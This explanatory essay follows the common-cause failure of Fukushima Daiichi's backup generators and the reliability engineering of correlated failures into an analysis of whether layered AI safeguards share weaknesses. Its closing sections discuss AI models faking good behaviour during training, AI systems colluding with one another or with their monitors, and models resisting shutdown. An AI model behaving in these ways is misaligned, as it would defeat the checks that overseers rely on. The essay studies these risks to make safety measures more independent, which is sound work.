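# Common-cause failure at Fukushima and the independence of layered AI safeguards

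## Why did the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi fail together?

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail from one shared cause. Older texts often use "common-mode failure" for much the same thing. It matters most in systems that rely on backups, because a backup helps only if it still works when the main component fails. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had a common-cause failure on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid and the emergency diesel generators started as designed, but within an hour a tsunami had knocked out all but one of them. Three reactors melted down. Designers of AI safeguards now face a related problem. Many plan to layer several imperfect protections and rely on one to catch what another misses, which works well only if the protections don't all fail for the same reason.

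### Why a stopped reactor needs electricity

The plant had six boiling water reactors, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had run since the 1970s. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium, and control rods stop the splitting by absorbing the neutrons that sustain it. But the fragments of split uranium are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay, which control rods cannot prevent. Unit 1's emergency condensers, which were meant to remove this decay heat, could carry away up to 6% of the reactor's full power, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), an assessment that about 180 experts prepared for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If nothing removes the decay heat, the cooling water boils off and the fuel overheats and melts.

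A reactor in trouble must be shut down, cooled and contained, according to *Overview of Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the interim report by the Japanese government's investigation committee. Cooling needs electricity. Many of the pumps run on alternating current (AC) from the grid or from generators. A few run on the reactor's own steam, but their controls still need direct current (DC) from batteries, as do the instruments that show operators how much water is in the reactor.

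Each unit had two emergency diesel generators, except Unit 6, which had three. Engineers call this redundancy, meaning that more than one component can do the same safety job. If each of two generators fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in ten thousand. This calculation assumes independence, meaning that the failure of one component does not change the probability that another fails. Diversity, which means making redundant components work in different ways, helps make failures more independent. For example, an air-cooled generator can keep running when a blocked seawater pipe would stop the one next to it.

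Defense in depth applies similar thinking to the whole plant, using successive layers of protection so that later ones can stop what earlier ones miss. Okamoto (2021), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*, lists five levels: prevent abnormal operation, keep it from escalating, control accidents that develop, manage a severe accident if control fails, and protect people if that fails too. The psychologist James Reason compared layered defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. If the holes fall at random, a few slices will block nearly everything, but a common cause makes a hole through several slices at once.

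### The sequence on 11 March

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already off for inspection.

The plant then lost grid power. It had several incoming power lines, but six of them led to the same substation, and up to four ran on the same pylons. The IAEA described the arrangement as redundant "but with a low degree of independence". When the earthquake brought down one pylon, Units 5 and 6 lost all their outside power.

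The diesel generators were there to supply power if the plant lost its connection to the grid. One of the thirteen was out of service for inspection. The other twelve started and were powering the safety systems within about a minute of the grid's loss, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). The plant then had power and cooling for about fifty minutes.

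At 14:49 the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast tsunami waves of 3 meters. It raised the forecast to 6 meters at 15:15 and to 10 meters or more at 15:30, by which time the first wave had already arrived. A second, larger wave passed an offshore gauge at about 15:35 and had reached the buildings by 15:37. The National Research Council found that Units 1 to 5 lost AC power within five minutes of the tsunami, and that Units 1, 2 and 4 lost battery power shortly after.

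Engineers at the site measure heights from a local datum about 0.7 meters below mean sea level. The seawater pumps stood at 4 meters, the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 meters, and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 meters. The plant's design basis, the set of events engineers build a plant to withstand, assumed a tsunami of 3.122 meters. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2011) estimated the actual tsunami at about 13 meters by calculation, because the waves had made direct measurement impossible. It put the flood around Units 1 to 4 at 11.5 to 15.5 meters, or 1.5 to 5.5 meters deep. Okamoto gives 14 meters for the wave, and *Factors of the Accident* (2013), a one-page summary from Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority, gives a flood height of 14 to 15 meters. The estimates differ largely because some are for the sea at the shore and others for the waterline among the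 buildings. Every estimate puts the water above the 10-meter ground that Units 1 to 4 stood on, which the earthquake had lowered by about 0.66 meters.

### Thirteen generators and what they had in common

Ten of the generators were in basements and used seawater for cooling. TEPCO added the other three, which were air-cooled and on ground floors, in the 1990s as part of its preparations for severe accidents. It chose air cooling because the existing seawater system was already at its rated capacity, so some of the diversity among the generators was a by-product of that limit.

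| Generators | Cooling | Location | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 2A, 3A, 3B, 4A | Seawater | Turbine building basements | Flooded (4A was already out of service) |
| 5A, 5B | Seawater | Turbine building basement | Stopped, though with no flood marks on them |
| 6A and Unit 6's third generator | Seawater | Basement of the reactor building annex | Stopped; the unit's seawater cooling had failed |
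| 2B, 4B | Air | Ground floor of a shared auxiliary building | Stayed dry, but their switchboards flooded |
| 6B | Air | Ground floor of a separate building | Kept running |

Water could stop a generator from powering the plant in at least three ways. It could flood the generator itself, the cooling pumps on the shore, or the switchboards that carried the electricity to where the plant needed it.

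The seawater pumps were the most exposed. TEPCO's *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami* compared when each piece of equipment failed with how far water had to travel to reach it. The pumps failed first, then the switchgear and generators, and equipment farther along the water's path generally failed later. Losing a pump could also stop a generator. Generator 2A, for example, is shut off by a low-pressure signal 60 seconds after its cooling pump stops. The generator's current began to climb at about 15:36:20 and its breaker opened at about 15:37:40. TEPCO thinks it highly probable that the loss of the pump stopped it.

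The air-cooled generators did not need such a pump, and two of them, 2B and 4B, stood high enough to stay dry. But their switchboards were in the basement of the same building and flooded, so the undamaged generators could not deliver power. The loss of switchgear also hampered the recovery. TEPCO reported that even where power supply trucks could be found, there was almost no working switchgear to connect them to.

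Like these two, generator 6B was air-cooled and above ground, but it stood on the higher terrace, where the flood was less than 1.5 meters deep. Its emergency switchgear was inside Unit 6's reactor building and stayed dry, so everything the generator needed to supply power survived. Workers then connected Unit 6 to Unit 5, using equipment that TEPCO had installed before the accident, and finished at 05:00 on 12 March. Generator 6B kept both reactors, which still had fuel in their cores, out of the disaster.

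The IAEA found that the emergency power system formally complied with the agency's own safety requirements. Its designers had allowed for a single failure, such as one generator not starting, and two generators per unit protect well against that. But nobody had done a thorough common-cause evaluation, which could have shown what a flood would do to the site. Engineers had tools for this, including the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its redundant partners.

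### Batteries

Batteries backed up the generators and were designed to last 8 to 10 hours without AC power. The batteries and DC panels in Units 1, 2 and 4 were on the basement floor and flooded, while those in Unit 3 survived on a mezzanine a few meters higher.

Unit 1 suffered most from the loss of power. Its two isolation condensers could cool the reactor for about ten hours by natural circulation, without pumps. They started automatically at 14:52, and the operators then closed and reopened valves to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. The valves happened to be shut when the tsunami arrived, and without power nobody could open them from the control room. The control circuits made things worse because they signal the condensers' isolation valves to close when they lose DC power, as a precaution against an undetected pipe break. Without instrument readings, the operators at first assumed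 that the condenser was working.

Unit 3's operators could still read their instruments and control steam-driven pumps, and they made the batteries last about two days by rationing them. One pump ran for about 20 hours and a second for about 14. The operators shut down the second on 13 March because they feared it would break. They planned to switch to a fire pump, but they couldn't lower the reactor's pressure, which they had to do first. By then the batteries were too depleted to restart the steam-driven pumps, and the core was damaged before fire trucks could get water in. Unit 2 had no DC power, but by luck its steam-driven pump ran without any control for nearly three days.

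The IAEA found that the flood disabled cooling provisions at the first three levels of defense in depth together. The flood also badly weakened the fourth level, severe accident management, because operators needed instruments and working valves. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but an explosion occurred there because hydrogen from Unit 3's damaged core leaked in through ducts the two units shared.

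### The dispute over Unit 1

The investigation commission of Japan's parliament, the National Diet, argued in 2012 that the tsunami did not disable system A, one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems. System A failed at 15:35 or 15:36. The official arrival times for the tsunami came from a gauge 1.5 kilometers offshore, and the commission estimated that the big wave reached the plant only at around 15:37. It also found it hard to see why a flood would disable system A a minute or two before system B. If the earthquake disabled system A, flood protection alone would not have been enough.

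The regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, replied in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), using recorder data that came to light after the commission had reported. The data give voltages once a minute up to 15:36:59. In the last of those minutes, the voltage at system A's switchboard dropped to almost zero, while the generator feeding it held steady at about 6,950 volts. So the generator was working, and a circuit breaker between the two had opened. Inspectors found no burning or other physical damage on the switchboard, but found that water had reached the contacts that trip that breaker. The aftershocks around that minute were slight. The layout could explain why system A failed first, since its switchboard stood nearer the loading entrance where the water came in, and a lavatory and other structures partly shielded system B's. According to TEPCO, workers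 had left the entrance's protective door open when they evacuated.

From photographs and the wave record, the regulator estimated that water surrounded the turbine building between 15:36:24 and 15:36:41. System A failed during a minute that includes those times but began 25 seconds before the earliest of them, so the timing alone cannot show whether the water arrived before the failure. The wet contacts and the undamaged generator are better evidence, and they make the flood a much more likely cause. The regulator could not see the commission's interview records because the parliamentary library declined to release them. Even if the commission were right about system A, its argument would not apply to the other generators, which failed over the next few minutes in roughly the order that the water reached their equipment.

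### The height of the wave on paper

The shared cause goes back to the tsunami height that the plant's designers chose in the 1960s. They used 3.122 meters, the level that a tide gauge 50 kilometers to the south had recorded in 1960, when a tsunami crossed the Pacific from Chile. They added no allowance for anything larger. Their records covered only a few hundred years and showed no great earthquake directly offshore, which they took as a sign of safety. Expecting so small a wave, TEPCO cut more than 20 meters off a bluff that stood 30 to 35 meters high and built Units 1 to 4 at 10 meters. According to the IAEA, TEPCO lowered the site mainly because of the cost of pumping seawater uphill.

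Later estimates of tsunami height rose. In 2002 a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers gave 5.7 meters, and TEPCO raised its seawater pumps in response. A 2009 update gave 6.1 meters. Both used a standard list of earthquake sources that left out the stretch of ocean trench facing Fukushima. In 2002, however, a government research body had warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along that trench. TEPCO tested this assumption in 2008 and got 9.3 meters at the pumps of Units 1 to 4 and up to 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site. A second calculation, based on a tsunami in 869, gave about 9 meters.

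TEPCO treated these scenarios as hypothetical. It asked the civil engineers to review the earthquake sources in 2009 and set up a working group in August 2010, but put no interim protection in place. It had some reason for doubt. Historical records showed no such earthquake off Fukushima, the government's disaster council had declined to adopt the warning, and surveys of old tsunami deposits gave mixed results. TEPCO also argued afterwards that the 2011 earthquake matched neither scenario because it ruptured a far larger area. That is true, but it is a weaker defense than it sounds, because the switchboards needed protection from water whatever earthquake sent it, and the 2008 estimate of 15.7 meters was very close to the 15.5 meters that came. The regulator at the time did not press TEPCO to act either. Japanese law did not yet require plants to reassess and upgrade in response to new knowledge,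 as it does now, and the tsunami part of an ongoing safety review was not due until 2016.

### Fukushima Daini

TEPCO's other plant on the same coast, Fukushima Daini, had four reactors running that afternoon and was originally designed for the same tsunami height, 3.122 meters. Its buildings stood at 12 meters. TEPCO estimated the wave there at about 9 meters, lower than at Daiichi, though water ran much higher up one side of the site. The tsunami still wrecked most of the seawater pumps, so Daini also lost much of its ability to shed heat. But one outside power line had survived the earthquake, as had most of the switchboards, and some emergency generators were still usable. After the 2002 recalculation, TEPCO had made buildings at Daini watertight, whereas at Daiichi it had raised the pumps.

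With power, the operators at Daini could read their instruments, lower the pressure in the reactors and pump in water by other routes. They restored the cooling system after three days, and Okamoto credits the surviving electricity with giving them that time. Daini was also lucky, because the rupture had sent out several trains of waves whose peaks arrived almost together and combined at Daiichi, but not at Daini.

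## How do engineers calculate the risk that backups fail together?

Engineers can greatly underestimate the risk that backups fail together if they simply multiply the backups' separate failure rates. For Fukushima Daiichi's thirteen emergency generators, this calculation would have made losing nearly all of them at once seem practically impossible. Nuclear engineers have known about this problem since the 1970s and have developed several ways to correct for it.

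### The beta factor

Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed the simplest correction in 1975. He divided a component's failures by cause. Some causes, such as a worn part, affect only that component. Others, such as bad fuel in a shared tank, also disable all its backups. The share of failures that come from shared causes is called beta.

Take three generators that each fail to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in a million attempts. Now suppose that beta is 0.1. Shared causes then account for a tenth of each generator's failures, a probability of 0.001, which leaves 0.009 for failures of its own. All three generators fail if a shared cause strikes or if each one happens to fail separately:

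0.001 + 0.009³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007 ≈ 0.001

That is about once in a thousand attempts, a thousand times as often as if the generators failed independently. A fourth generator barely helps, because it reduces only the 0.0000007, which was already negligible. If failures were independent, it would cut the risk a hundredfold. For n components, each with failure probability Q, the chance that all of them fail is about βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ. Adding components reduces only the second term, so the total never falls below βQ.

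### Estimating beta from operating records

The 0.1 in the example is only an illustration. Engineers estimate real values from a database of equipment failures that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists four conditions for a common-cause event. Two or more components in the same system at the same plant must fail or degrade. They must do so close enough in time to endanger the safety function. A single shared cause must be responsible, and that cause must not be the failure of equipment outside the components' boundary.

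For a pair of components, beta is roughly the number of common-cause events divided by the number of all failure events. Ma and Kvarfordt counted about 153 independent cases of US emergency diesel generators failing to start between 2006 and 2020, and one common-cause event, which gives a beta of about 1/154, or 0.0065. They then combined this with a starting estimate drawn from many types of component, which raised it to 0.0083. Both figures are less than a tenth of the value in the example.

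Fleming's model also overestimates the risk for large groups, because it assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group. In practice, a shared cause may disable only two of four generators. NRC guidance such as *Guidelines on Modeling Common-Cause Failures in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-5485, 1998) describes models with more parameters. The Multiple Greek Letter model adds gamma, the share of common-cause failures that reach at least a third component, and delta, the share of those that reach a fourth. The alpha factor model gives the same information in a form that is easier to count, using the shares of failure events in which exactly one component fails, exactly two fail, and so on.

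Ma and Kvarfordt estimate a beta of 0.0072, a gamma of 0.48 and a delta of 0.35 for a group of four US generators. The table applies these estimates to generators that each fail to start 1% of the time.

| Number of generators | All fail, per million attempts, if independent | With a beta factor of 0.1 | With estimates from US records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 | 181 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 | 28 |
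| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 12 |

By the US estimates, adding a fourth generator cuts the risk that all the generators fail together by a bit more than half. That is a much larger reduction than in Fleming's model, but much smaller than the hundredfold reduction if the generators failed independently.

The last column rests on very little evidence. The single common-cause event disabled two generators, so to apply it to a group of three, the analysts assumed an even chance that it would have disabled the third as well. Their 90% range for the share of failure events that disable all three runs from 0.00007 to 0.0088, a factor of about 130. New evidence is also arriving more slowly. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that the database gained about 33 common-cause events a year across all types of equipment between 1997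 and 2001, but only about three a year between 2017 and 2020. The decline is good for safety, but it makes the factors harder to estimate.

The factors also vary a lot with what the components share. Ma and Kvarfordt found the highest factors for traveling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. When extreme conditions block at least one screen in a pair, they block both about 15% of the time, which makes sense if the screens draw on the same water.

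### Floods and earthquakes

TEPCO would not have learned about the tsunami risk from any of these factors. Analysts collect the US data for each reactor unit separately, and Ma and colleagues note a concern that applying the factors across several units would overstate the risk, since equipment in different units probably has less in common. But at Fukushima Daiichi, one flood disabled generators belonging to all six units. The database has a code for acts of nature, but its entry for vibration excludes earthquakes. Under the rule about outside equipment, the two air-cooled generators that stayed dry while their switchboards flooded would probably not count as failed.

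Engineers analyze floods and earthquakes separately. They estimate how often a hazard of each size will strike the site. Then they work out what each size would disable by comparing water levels with the height of the equipment, or by estimating how likely each component is to break at a given strength of shaking. They multiply the frequency of the hazard by the chance that it disables all the backups to get the frequency of losing all the backups that way.

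Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 30 years and has three generators with the US figures above. All three would fail to start in about one outage in 35,000, so ordinary failures would black out the plant about once in a million years. Now suppose a flood high enough to disable all three comes once in a thousand years. Flooding would then cause blackouts a thousand times as often as ordinary failures, and buying better generators would make almost no difference. But if analysts wrongly believe such a flood comes once in ten million years, they will calculate that flooding adds only a tenth to the risk from ordinary failures, and will judge the plant very safe.

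The height of the site depended on TEPCO's tsunami assumption, which was too low, so a single error left most of the backups exposed to flooding at the same time. No calculation about the generators themselves could have revealed the problem.

### Separately written programs

Components can also fail together without an outside cause, because the same cases are difficult for all of them. The best evidence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. The Airbus A310 used a version of this idea for its slats and flaps, running two programs and disconnecting the system if their outputs differed too much.

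*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated test cases, so that a shared set wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

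Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities, so having different teachers didn't help much either.

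About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same error. They also suggested that unusual mistakes may be easier to catch in testing, so the common ones remain.

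Knight and Leveson pointed out most of the experiment's limits themselves. The experiment covered one problem, the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the common faults. Two programs that fail on the same case may also give different wrong answers, which a comparison could catch. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of the critics of misdescribing it.

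Redundancy still helped a great deal. By the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while an average pair failed together on only about 13. If the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together less than once.

### The mathematics of hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why engineers should expect separately written programs to fail together. They considered all the programs that competent people might write for a task, and defined θ(x) as the fraction of those programs that fail on case x. The harder the case, the higher its θ.

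Now pick two programs at random. On any particular case their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate at which both fail, average this over all the cases that come up in use. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

probability that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, there would be only the first term. The variance measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread, and it can't be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every case that comes up in practice is equally difficult.

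Suppose that each program fails 1% of the time on the easy 90% of cases and 51% of the time on the hard 10%. The average failure rate is 6%, so if their failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.36% of the time. The variance in the failure rate across cases adds 2.25 percentage points, for a total of 2.6%, about seven times as much. The total is higher because 85% of the first program's failures are on the hard cases, where the second program also fails about half the time. Adding a third program reduces the rate at which all of them fail by only about half, to 1.3%.

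Majority voting does worse. With three programs, at least two are wrong in 5.2% of cases, hardly better than the 6% for a single program. Slightly more than half of the programs fail on each hard case, so with a very large number of programs the vote would be wrong on nearly all the hard cases. These make up 10% of the total, so the system would be less reliable than a single program.

These results apply to programs that come from the same pool. A later model, by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, covers teams that must use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, explain that this model replaces the variance with a covariance, which measures whether cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. The covariance can be negative. If each method in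 the example had its own separate 10% of hard cases, two programs would fail together only 0.11% of the time, less often than if their failures were independent. Popov and Littlewood think the covariance probably isn't negative in practice. They also warn that some kinds of testing make programs more alike. For instance, developers who test two programs by comparing their answers will find the mistakes that only one program makes but miss the ones that both make in the same way.

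Directly measuring how often two programs fail together is impractical when joint failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level. If a joint failure occurs once in a billion hours, observing one would take more than 100,000 years of running the system, on average. Writing many versions of a program also used to be expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this again now that language models write the versions cheaply.

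### Remedies after Fukushima

Engineers mostly try to remove shared causes or keep them from reaching every component. The obvious method is separation, or placing backups far enough apart that one fire or flood can't reach them all. Generator 6B survived partly because it stood on a higher terrace. But separation doesn't protect against a hazard large enough to reach every backup, such as an earthquake, or against the failure of a part the backups share, such as a switchboard fed by two distant generators.

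Diversity helps against causes that distance doesn't stop, such as a design fault or a blocked supply of seawater, but only if the backups differ in the part that the shared cause affects. Air cooling protected generators from the loss of the seawater pumps but didn't protect basement switchboards from flooding. According to NRC guidance, components with a high potential to fail from a common cause are usually similar in characteristics such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, so changing only the manufacturer may leave them alike in other ways. Diversity also costs money because a plant must stock parts and train people for each type of equipment.

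Plants can also protect equipment from the hazard itself with seawalls, watertight doors and higher foundations. Regulators demanded more of this after 2011. In March 2012 the NRC told US plants to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards using current methods. Japan's new rules, which took effect in July 2013, require plants to set a new design tsunami for their site and protect important equipment against it. These protections still depend on estimating the hazard well, because a seawall only stops waves up to the height engineers designed it for. Watertight rooms behind the wall reduce the plant's dependence on that estimate, as long as their doors are closed when the water arrives.

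Because any such estimate may be wrong, regulators also required equipment for events beyond the design basis. In March 2012, the NRC ordered plants to prepare to keep their reactors cool during a long loss of AC power across the whole site. They must rely first on installed equipment such as batteries, then on portable pumps and generators stored at the plant, and finally on equipment from elsewhere. The US industry's program, FLEX, includes two national centers that can send equipment to any plant. Japan's rules also require mobile power supplies and pumps.

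Portable equipment is less likely to fail along with the plant's installed equipment, but so far it is much less reliable than what it replaces. Linthicum and Powell's *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data*, which uses records from 99 US plants up to about 2019, estimates that a portable diesel generator fails to start 4.35% of the time and has a 24.7% chance of failing during 24 hours of operation, so roughly one in four would not last the first day. The 24-hour figure is uncertain because plants seldom run the generators for more than an hour and a few early failures strongly affect the estimate. Linthicum and Powell hope it will fall as plants fix the causes and collect more data. Even a generator that works three times in four is valuable after a flood has destroyed all the others. But crews must still get it across a damaged site, and they may find almost no working switchgear to connect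 it to, as happened at Fukushima Daiichi.

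## Is there reason to think that AI safety measures share a weakness?

There is reason to think so, at least for the methods companies use to train AI models to behave well. Many of these methods rest on the same few assumptions, so several could fail together if one assumption is wrong. The case is mostly theoretical, and it is weaker for safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring.

### Why developers use layers

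No AI safeguard is reliable enough to trust alone. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, reports that skilled attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time given ten tries. It sorts the available protections into four layers: training, controls on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm.

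In the full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe defense in depth as "layers of independent safeguards". A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter both the requests and the answers, and monitor for misuse. Some layers, such as controls on the materials for a biological attack, need not involve AI. The report's analogy is infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together prevent many infections that any one of them would miss.

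The leading companies reason in much the same way. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cites nuclear power, aerospace and autonomous vehicles as models for its approach, in which an incident would require every layer to fail. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defense against AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The first is to train the model well, and the second is to use monitoring and access controls, which should limit the harm even if the training fails. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still call that paper the best account of their DeepMind team's overall vision.

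Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that people and AI do. It responds to LabSafety Bench, which tests whether AI models recognize laboratory hazards. The LabSafety Bench paper judged current models unsafe for laboratory use because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that a model in a laboratory would be a second checker working alongside a person. People miss hazards when they are tired, absorbed in a task or used to bad practice, and a model doesn't get tired.

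Radpour calculates that if a person catches 80% of hazards and a model catches 70%, both will miss only 6%. For a tired person on a night shift who catches 50%, the model would cut the share of missed hazards from 50% to 15%. Both results come from multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes that the person's and the model's errors are independent. That is more plausible when the errors have different causes, but some hazards may be hard for most people and models to spot, just as some cases in Knight and Leveson's experiment caused several programs to fail.

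Radpour also concedes that the errors become correlated when people defer to the AI. In the extreme case, someone who stops looking and trusts the model will miss the 30% of hazards that the model misses, instead of the 20% they would miss working alone. Better evidence for the argument comes from a clinical study that Radpour cites, in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. However, this result doesn't show that the errors were independent.

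### Seven techniques and the conditions that could defeat them

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out whether safety techniques share weaknesses. In its opening example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together, because nine of them then add no protection.

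Even a small overlap in how safeguards fail removes most of the benefit of layering them. With a beta factor of 0.1, all ten safeguards would fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as if they were independent.

Dung and Mai chose seven techniques, some in wide use and others only proposals:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model toward the answers that human raters prefer.
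- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of the raters with an AI that applies written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn what the supervisor intended without copying its mistakes.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend.
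- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs. Developers train a new AI to match the combined result, then repeat the process.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, with explicit uncertainty, but would not pursue goals.

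They then asked which of these techniques would have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions, which they call failure modes. The table gives their published answers.

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers can or will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
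| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
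| Models carry lessons from safety training into new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

Researchers have already produced the narrow-training problem in experiments. They trained models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in unrelated areas too.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven weaknesses, and the last two match on all seven. Dung and Mai trace this to a shared production process, in which developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and then adjust its behavior. Companies like these techniques because they are cheap to add to that process. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI avoid most of the same weaknesses, but they cost much more and may produce less capable systems. Diversity is expensive in AI, as it is at a nuclear plant, though the main exception is representation engineering,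 which is cheap and has only two of the weaknesses in the table.

One recommendation Dung and Mai draw from this pattern is that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often. For example, if a company already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time, adding an independent one that fails 30% of the time would lower the joint failure rate to 3%. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, would lower it only to 5%.

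They suggest that publicly funded projects pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since private companies fear falling behind their competitors. Of the two, they favor Scientist AI because it doesn't depend on people to break down every task. For the leading companies, they recommend research on adding debate to standard training, with representation engineering as a further layer. They also want more research on how models generalize from safety training to new situations, a problem that threatens six of the seven techniques. They think developers should keep some methods in reserve in case models start to resist being shut down.

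### How much the analysis shows

The table conflicts with the paper's text in a few places. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, yet their table lists it as prone to neither. This contradiction appears in both the October 2025 preprint, Dung and Mai (2025), and the conference version. The text is probably right, because they later name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception might not threaten. Iterated amplification would then have four weaknesses instead of two, which would weaken the main reason for recommending it.

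They also omit dangerous generalization from representation engineering's weaknesses at one point, after calling it a key concern. The omission matters for the plan to combine representation engineering with debate, because dangerous generalization is the only weakness clearly listed for both in the table.

Dung and Mai examined only ways of building a safe model. They set aside monitoring, safety tests and governance, which they consider promising partly because these work differently. Their analysis therefore covers DeepMind's first line of defense but not its second. It gives a reason to count three common training methods as little more than one layer, but it doesn't show that monitors would fail along with them. Some of the same conditions could still affect monitors. A monitor that is itself an AI model might collude with the system it watches or struggle to judge work that is hard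 to check, while controls on dangerous biological materials wouldn't have either problem.

Two techniques can also share a failure mode without always failing together. Suppose a condition holds in 10% of cases, and each of two techniques fails only under that condition, 20% of the time and independently of the other. Each technique then fails in 2% of all cases, and both fail in 0.4%. That is ten times the rate if they were fully independent, but a fifth of the rate for one technique alone. The table contains no such probabilities, so a company cannot use it to work out how much protection a second technique would add. It also gives all seven conditions equal weight, although one likely condition could matter more than several unlikely ones. Dung and Mai describe the work as exploratory and expect new evidence to change it.

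### The comparison with Fukushima

Few writers on AI safety mention Fukushima. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list it with disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger explosion, but draw a lesson about organizations. They argue that people knew of the dangers beforehand but that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. OpenAI refers to nuclear safety only in general terms, as do Dung and Mai. A detailed comparison with the plant's generators is therefore an inference from their work, and they may not agree with it.

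A sudden rise in AI ability is the closest match for the flood. Whether the tsunami disabled a piece of equipment depended largely on how high it stood, and several training methods also seem to work only up to a certain level of AI ability. Human feedback fails once the raters can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Debate should keep working at higher levels, because the judge only has to follow an argument. But Dung and Mai doubt that it would work at every level, since a gorilla could not judge a debate between humans. Weak-to-strong generalization fails if a new model is too capable for the previous one to supervise, and a single large jump in ability could exceed the limits of all three methods at once.

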